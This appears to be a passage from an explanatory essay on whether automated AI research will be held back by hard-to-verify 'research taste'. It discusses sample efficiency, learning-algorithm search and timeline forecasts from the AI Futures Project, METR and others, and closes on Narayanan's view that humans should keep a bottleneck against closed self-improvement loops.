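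More computing power and patience do not make that test safe. Alignment research is therefore one of the areas where a gap is most likely to remain after engineering is automated, unless tests on weaker systems turn out to be a good guide to stronger ones. A company might automate the work of making models more capable while still being unable to verify its safety research.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, have a broader reason to expect a human bottleneck. Kapoor helped run the experiment in which agents did badly on questions from two unpublished papers. But Narayanan does not base his argument on such failures, because AI might soon overcome them. He argues that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, which leaves people with essential work between the tasks that is hard to formalise.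 He adds that scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so researchers who produce more papers may be aiming for the wrong thing. Their ideas may also become more alike if everyone uses similar models.

He cites software as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have benefited. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, he advises people to develop taste and judgement because these will complement AI.

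Narayanan may be right that some human work will remain, but how much remains matters more. By the bottleneck formula, if people still did 5% of the work at its old speed, research could go up to 20 times as fast. His argument also doesn't explain why the human share would stop shrinking. For example, choosing experiments for a fixed problem once seemed hard to specify as a task, but TasteVal now specifies it as one.

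How long the gap lasts probably depends on why a task is hard to verify. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* objects to treating all such tasks as one category, and a reader commenting on it predicts that AI will automate the ones that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the others. Much of AI research belongs to this group, since a company can test an idea by training a model with it. But expensive tests produce few results, so how long the gap lasts for these tasks depends on how many results a model needs to learn from.

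### Learning from few examples

A researcher who finishes two projects a year has seen only 20 results after a decade, yet may have much better judgement than a beginner. If a company has 1,000 researchers working at that pace, and a model can learn from all their results, the model gets 2,000 results a year.

| Results the model needs | Equivalent to | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | One researcher's first decade | 4 days |
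| 14,500 | The papers IdeaScientist learned from | 7 years |
| 5.3 million | The scored attempts of DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 2,650 years |

The main uncertainty about how long the gap will last is sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner improves per example. Slow feedback would make training unworkable for a model that learned like R1-Zero, but would hardly matter for one that could learn from as few examples as a person does. AI agents can also shorten the wait for feedback by running their own experiments, if the company has enough chips.

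Models at first learn much less efficiently than people. In his interview with Patel, Amodei called this a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words, far more than people encounter. Someone who took in 30,000 words a day for 30 years would reach about 330 million, or about one three-thousandth of a trillion. Amodei suggested that a model's initial training does part of what evolution did for people, because a model starts with random numbers, while a brain does not start blank. He said that trained models are very good at learning from whatever is in their context, the text they can consider at once, which can be about a million tokens long.

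Patel raised an objection he associated with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning: a system that learned as people do would not need specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet or web browser. Amodei replied that companies build these environments to produce general ability, not to teach every skill separately. Reed draws the opposite conclusion from the same practice, citing an account by Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, that an engineer typically spends a week on one to fix a single failure. He also argues that models have gained more ability per unit of computing power mainly because of better data, not better algorithms.

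The direct evidence on whether models can learn judgement from a few examples is mixed. Examples helped only some models on TASTE, and IdeaScientist's finished proposals barely improved after training on 14,500 papers. Training on LMCA's ratings, fewer than 1,500 sets, helped more, though perhaps only by teaching a model to give less credit for fluent writing.

People may also learn less efficiently than they seem to. A young researcher learns partly from advisers, who pass on conclusions from projects the researcher never saw. And if experienced researchers agree about proposals only slightly more often than they would by chance, they may not have learned much from their few examples, so models would have less catching up to do.

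People learn more from each example than models do. A researcher whose experiment fails can read the logs and work out why, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduces the whole attempt to one number. Methods such as SDPO, in which a model learns from an analysis of its own mistakes, are meant to reduce this difference.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, has dismissed most supposed limits on AI, but in *AI Futures Model* he called data efficiency and continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job) especially plausible ones. In December 2025, he thought human-level performance at both might be only a few years away, though he was unsure. He also doubted that automating AI research required either. Many copies of a model can work at once and pool what they learn, which might make up for learning little from each example. Pooling works well for experiments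 that last a day, but it can't help much with Mars missions because there are too few of them to learn from.

### Searching for a better learning algorithm

Todd expects a faster solution. He argues that more efficient learning algorithms would speed up progress on hard-to-verify tasks, and that finding them is probably itself a verifiable task, so it could happen in as little as a year. Parts of the search are indeed verifiable. The waiting times in the table are approximate.

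| Question about a new algorithm | How to check | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Does a small model learn the same text from less data? | Train it with both algorithms and compare errors | Minutes to days |
| Does a model master an unfamiliar game in fewer attempts? | Count the attempts | Hours to days |
| Does the gain survive in a full-sized model? | Run a large training run | Weeks to months |
| Does the model keep learning on the job without losing old skills? | Use it for real work | Months |
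| Does it learn to choose good research questions? | Compare its choices with later results | Years |

A search for a better learning algorithm can get plenty of quick scores from small models and unfamiliar games. Full-sized training runs are expensive, but their results are fairly clear. However, an algorithm could do well on all of these tests and still be no better at learning research judgement, which is the purpose of the search.

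Reed similarly doubts that AI researchers confined to a data centre could tell which of two continual-learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. A company can partly get around this by letting both algorithms learn from records of its research projects up to 2024, then comparing how well they predict which projects succeeded in 2025. This would take days instead of years. But the records would contain only projects that someone chose to fund, and if the company tested hundreds of algorithms this way, the best result might be due to luck.

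Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He was impressed by how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics, where it took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the motion of fluids.

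Patel concedes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, while mathematicians mainly want understanding. Patiently trying many combinations of known ideas is therefore much more valuable to AI companies. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, published in 2017. Researchers had already identified one of its main ingredients, and an AI researcher he knows thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

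This is a good reason to think AI research needs less taste than mathematics does, but it doesn't show that models can already do the search. In InnovationEval, GPT-5.6 Sol had a measurable goal but achieved only a small part of the improvement that people had found. Newer models are better, but Todd's one-year figure remains speculative. Even if researchers found the right algorithm within a year, they could need several more years to learn that it had improved a model's judgement.

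### Forecasts that depend on research taste

The AI Futures Project's model has separate inputs for coding and research taste. It predicts when an "Automated Coder" could replace a company's entire coding staff, and then when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would have research taste equal to the best human researcher's. Between those two dates, engineering would be automated but research judgement would not.

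One important input is how fast taste improves. In the project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the three forecasters' median estimates were roughly 2.3, 2.69 and 3 standard deviations of human researchers' taste per year of progress at the 2025 pace. If taste followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 researchers would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the median. At a rate of 3, a model would go from median to best in about 13 months. At 2.3, it would need about 17 months, and at 0.5, about six and a half years.

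Early results from TasteVal led one forecaster to raise his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3, although TasteVal covers only the part of taste that is easier to check.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They used several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
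|---|---|
| Full model, fitted to METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up progress | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of how AI's benefit to research grows with its ability | July or December 2027 |
| Projection of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Projection of staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

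The dates are close together but not independent, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic or METR's report on it. The report was the biggest reason for the new forecast. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) notes that the index behind METR's estimate sped up from about 15 points a year to about 29, but an index of mostly checkable tests could easily miss a slower improvement in judgement.

The forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's median date for full automation of coding was mid-2032, but he now expects the more demanding milestone in 2027. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. The forecasters deserve credit for revising the forecast, but a model that was so wrong in August may be wrong again.

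ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tests the forecast against slower improvement in judgement. This version splits taste in two. "Transfer" is how much of a gain in a small experiment survives at full scale, which a company can measure. "Validity" is how much of the measured gain is a real improvement, which is much harder to check. If both improve by 3 standard deviations a year, AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in June 2027. If validity improves by only 0.5 a year, the date moves to February 2029.

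A sixfold cut in the hard-to-verify input therefore delays the result by 20 months, because faster progress elsewhere makes up for much of the cut. This is the clearest available estimate of how much the gap matters, but the figure of 0.5 is an assumption, since nobody has measured how fast validity is improving. At a rate of zero, the delay could be far longer.

Taste also affects whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI research is fully automated. Suppose the first doubling of AI's contribution to research takes six months. If each further doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, all the doublings before progress reaches a physical limit fit into 20 months. If each takes 20% longer, the first ten take 13 years. The 20% figure was the median in the December 2025 model, counting only improvements in taste, but doublings sped up in 38% of its simulations. With more chips,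 the slower case would take less than 13 years.

Taste plays a smaller part in other forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not separate taste from software engineering, so it cannot show a period in which AI lacks only taste. It also criticises the AI Futures Model as too sensitive to one assumption about time horizons, which could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, puts the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Both forecasts predate METR's November report.

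### Could the limit be permanent?

There is little support for a permanent limit. Reed expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, and Amodei's 5% doubt applies only to the next ten years. People have never had a verifier for choosing research questions either, yet some have apparently learned to choose them well. Machines could in principle learn from the same sources, such as advisers, old results and their own failures.

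When a question has no agreed answer, people don't know the answer any better than models do, but they may still want the final say about what research is for. Narayanan considers a human bottleneck essential for keeping control of AI and thinks regulators should focus on preventing fully closed loops, in which AI systems improve themselves without people. Such a limit could last as long as people chose to enforce it, even after models had better research taste than anyone at the company developing them.
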